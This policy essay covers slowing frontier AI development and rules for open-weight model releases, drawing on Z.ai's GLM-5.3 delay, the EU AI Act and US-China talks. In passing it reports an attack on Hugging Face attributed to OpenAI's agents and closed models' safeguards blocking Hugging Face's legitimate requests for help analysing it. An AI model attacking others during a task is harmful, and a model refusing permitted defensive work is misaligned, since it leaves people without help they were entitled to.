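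Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much of the dispute between Lifland and Amodei is about this belief. A year could make a large difference if the remaining safety problems mostly need careful work, but if they need a scientific breakthrough, nobody can say how long a slowdown should last.

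### What Anthropic's own slowdown achieved

Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" for such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

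In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, which by his estimate keeps the company moving at about 94% of its usual speed during those weeks. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a later product launch may cost a company a lot of money without making much difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

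The delay may be more useful for the safety and security work Anthropic does in the meantime. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Better security also protects whatever lead Anthropic has, because someone who stole its model weights would catch up immediately.

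Waiting periods would slow progress more. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimated how much each rule would delay two milestones if developers followed it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

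| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer period is based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering even small improvements to a model. Still, they suggest that the proposed law would use up most of a four-month lead over open-weight models by the second milestone, unless the developers of those models also had to wait.

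Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This is a notable concession from the head of a leading developer, since a leader-only strategy assumes that other companies' conduct doesn't matter. Amodei also admits that being the leader makes it easier to move other companies towards better safety practices but speeds up the whole field.

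Some critics want governments to go further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Others distrust regulators. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

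The coordination Amodei asks for has more support from companies than from governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China responded by calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast developers in either country work.

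## What can rules on open-weight release add to the leader's care?

Rules on open-weight release can give defenders more time before a dangerous model becomes public and can make some published models harder to run, but they can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The European Union requires developers of the most capable open-weight models to test them and reduce their risks. The United States reportedly leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests.

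The leading developer cannot control what other companies publish. But those companies decide whether to publish, hosting firms decide whom to serve, and governments can restrict computing hardware or make agreements with each other.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

The company that trained a model can keep its weights from outsiders only until it publishes them. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which studies AI governance in China, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason for a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

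Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks. It had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this improvement as more than the designers had aimed for. During the delay, Z.ai evaluated the model with selected security firms and gave only them access to the most sensitive exploit-building features. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

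Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as planned, according to the Chinese news site IT Home. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* describes the two-week delay as a period of evaluation and hardening, but neither report gives test results, so it is unclear whether the delay made the published model safer. Anyone with the weights could train away refusals Z.ai had added, and Z.ai's limits on exploit-building now applied only to its own service.

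The delay gave defenders about half a month. In the earlier example, defenders need six months and the lag is four to seven, so their margin is between −2 and +1 months. An extra half month raises it to between −1.5 and +1.5. That could be enough for a company that has nearly finished its repairs, but it was probably far too short for the 269 projects on Z.ai's list, since Anthropic's similar ledger gained only 15 fixes in September and October.

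A longer delay helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. If developer *i* could publish one *Lᵢ* months after the leader and waits another *wᵢ* months for testing, the time before anyone can download such a model is

*L* = min(*Lᵢ* + *wᵢ*)

Suppose one developer is ready to release a model after four months and another after six. If the first waits one month, defenders gain a month. If the first waits a year but the second releases as soon as it is ready, defenders gain only two months.

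A rule covering only American developers would do little at present. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 84 days behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's count, so delaying Ergo would not have changed when the first model of that quality became available.

### Hosting and hardware

Once the weights are public, governments can still regulate the companies that host the largest models for most of their users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should rely more on firms that provide access to models and abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

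GLM-5.3's licence includes a small measure of this kind. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it sells access to the model. The rule would cover Amazon and Microsoft but presumably not most specialist hosting firms, so a customer turned away by a large host could go to a specialist one.

A law that covered every host would close that gap, but people could still run downloaded copies on rented servers or, if the model is small enough, at home.

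Controls on computing hardware mainly slow the training of the next model. The United States has tightened its controls since October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress also want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

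Chip controls can limit how many copies of a downloaded model a country runs, but they are much too coarse to stop a criminal group from running one. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs only 64 chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. If suitable, those chips could run more than 13,000 copies.

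Governments could also try to apply export controls to the weights themselves. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Ordinary export controls would require a developer to check each user's identity before allowing a download. According to Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

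### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats open-weight models more leniently unless they are very capable. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

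The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general models could cause. Developers of these models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. Article 55 requires them to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market.

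The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after

10²⁵ / (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

A model with serious cyber capabilities could therefore fall below the threshold, especially as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can still classify such a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities. But someone has to notice those capabilities first, preferably before the weights are public.

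The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could end all access to a closed model within the EU, but it would leave existing copies of an open-weight model in use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

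### American tests and Chinese rules

The American framework covers fewer models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain AI models before release. On 4 August officials described the resulting tests to AI companies. The tests are voluntary and apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*.

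These details come from people who knew about the framework, because the White House did not plan to publish the text. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, while a later Reuters report describes one for open-weight models in general. The difference matters little for a model like GLM-5.3, which is open-weight and not American. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might later review open-weight models that make a leap in capability.

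In late November, a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was still the administration's "clear and long-standing policy," according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Officials were also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Either measure might make American firms less dependent on Chinese developers, but hackers could still download models.

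A stricter American law might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

The Next Web reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has endorsed open weights while stressing human control over AI. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they affect a developer's own chatbot much more than weights that people download abroad. The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, presents openness as a national strategy and accuses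 the United States of trying to build an exclusive American-led bloc.

### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

Although none exists now, an agreement between the two countries could cover the developers of nearly all the leading open-weight models. It could require both sides to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and to delay publication if a model failed.

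The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had begun and he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models "before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Release could include publishing weights, but Bessent did not mention open-weight models or limits on them. He also said Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their meeting included this agreement.

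Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an agreement would be easier if the United States also had leading open-weight models, because both countries would then be restricting their own companies. If only China had models capable enough for the rules to cover, it might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety.

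The obvious drawback of his plan is that more well-funded developers would publish capable models before any agreement existed, and without safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. Even a perfect agreement would cover only future releases.

### Who wants which rules?

Anthropic does not ask for a ban on open weights. In July 2026 Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He argued that banning Chinese models in the United States would do little about the real threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

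In its statement, Anthropic asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as chip controls and action against distillation. Required tests would close the gap in the American framework. Amodei thinks they are especially important in biology, where he fears attackers could make a pandemic virus quickly while defenders would need years to respond.

Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urges lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports much of the internet. Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic the only one of the three big closed developers not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic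 sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

The comparison with open-source software holds well for competition and innovation but less well for safety. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they can publish a fix that makes its users safer. But a new version of an open-weight model doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who keeps using the old one.

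The Cato Institute acknowledges valid concerns about cyber security and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but it opposes policies that favour closed models over open ones. It cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of how open models are useful, although it wrongly names Claude as the attacker instead of OpenAI's agents. The example still supports its argument because, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, closed models' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack.

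The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes protecting leading American developers from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The developers want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models that meet both conditions may be narrow.

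A schedule would tell defenders when to expect a new model, which they usually don't know now. But developers would also be under pressure to pass a model because its date had arrived. Evaluators would have to test each model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The plan would not affect Chinese releases, except by drawing away some of their users.

An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes bans but argues that open-weight models should not be exempt from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems the most consistent position for a government that already tests closed models. An exemption makes sense for weak models but is hard to justify for a model that can build working exploits, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release.

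### What does a release add to existing risk?

Testers still need a way to decide which results should delay a release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose looking at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Their test has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
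2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful but did not examine whether a person could do it just as easily another way.

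GLM-5.3 shows why the first step matters. Its release probably added a good deal for someone trying to attack a browser, since it could build complete exploits and Kimi K3, which people could already download, had built none in government tests. Yet both models scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so the release seemed to add almost nothing in general ability.

The answer also depends on what the tester compares the model with. Closed models could already build such exploits, but most users could use those models only with safeguards. Comparing each model only with the latest open-weight release would hide the gradual increase in risk that OpenAI warned about with gpt-oss. A regulator could avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level in biology.

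The fifth step suggests a better way to set the length of a delay. When Z.ai set its delay at two weeks, the maintainers of 269 projects could not yet have fixed most of the flaws it had listed. A rule could instead allow publication once users had installed fixes for a set number of the most serious flaws. Some devices will never get a fix, so the rule would also need a date when the delay ends regardless, and the same wait would have to apply to every developer with an equally capable model.
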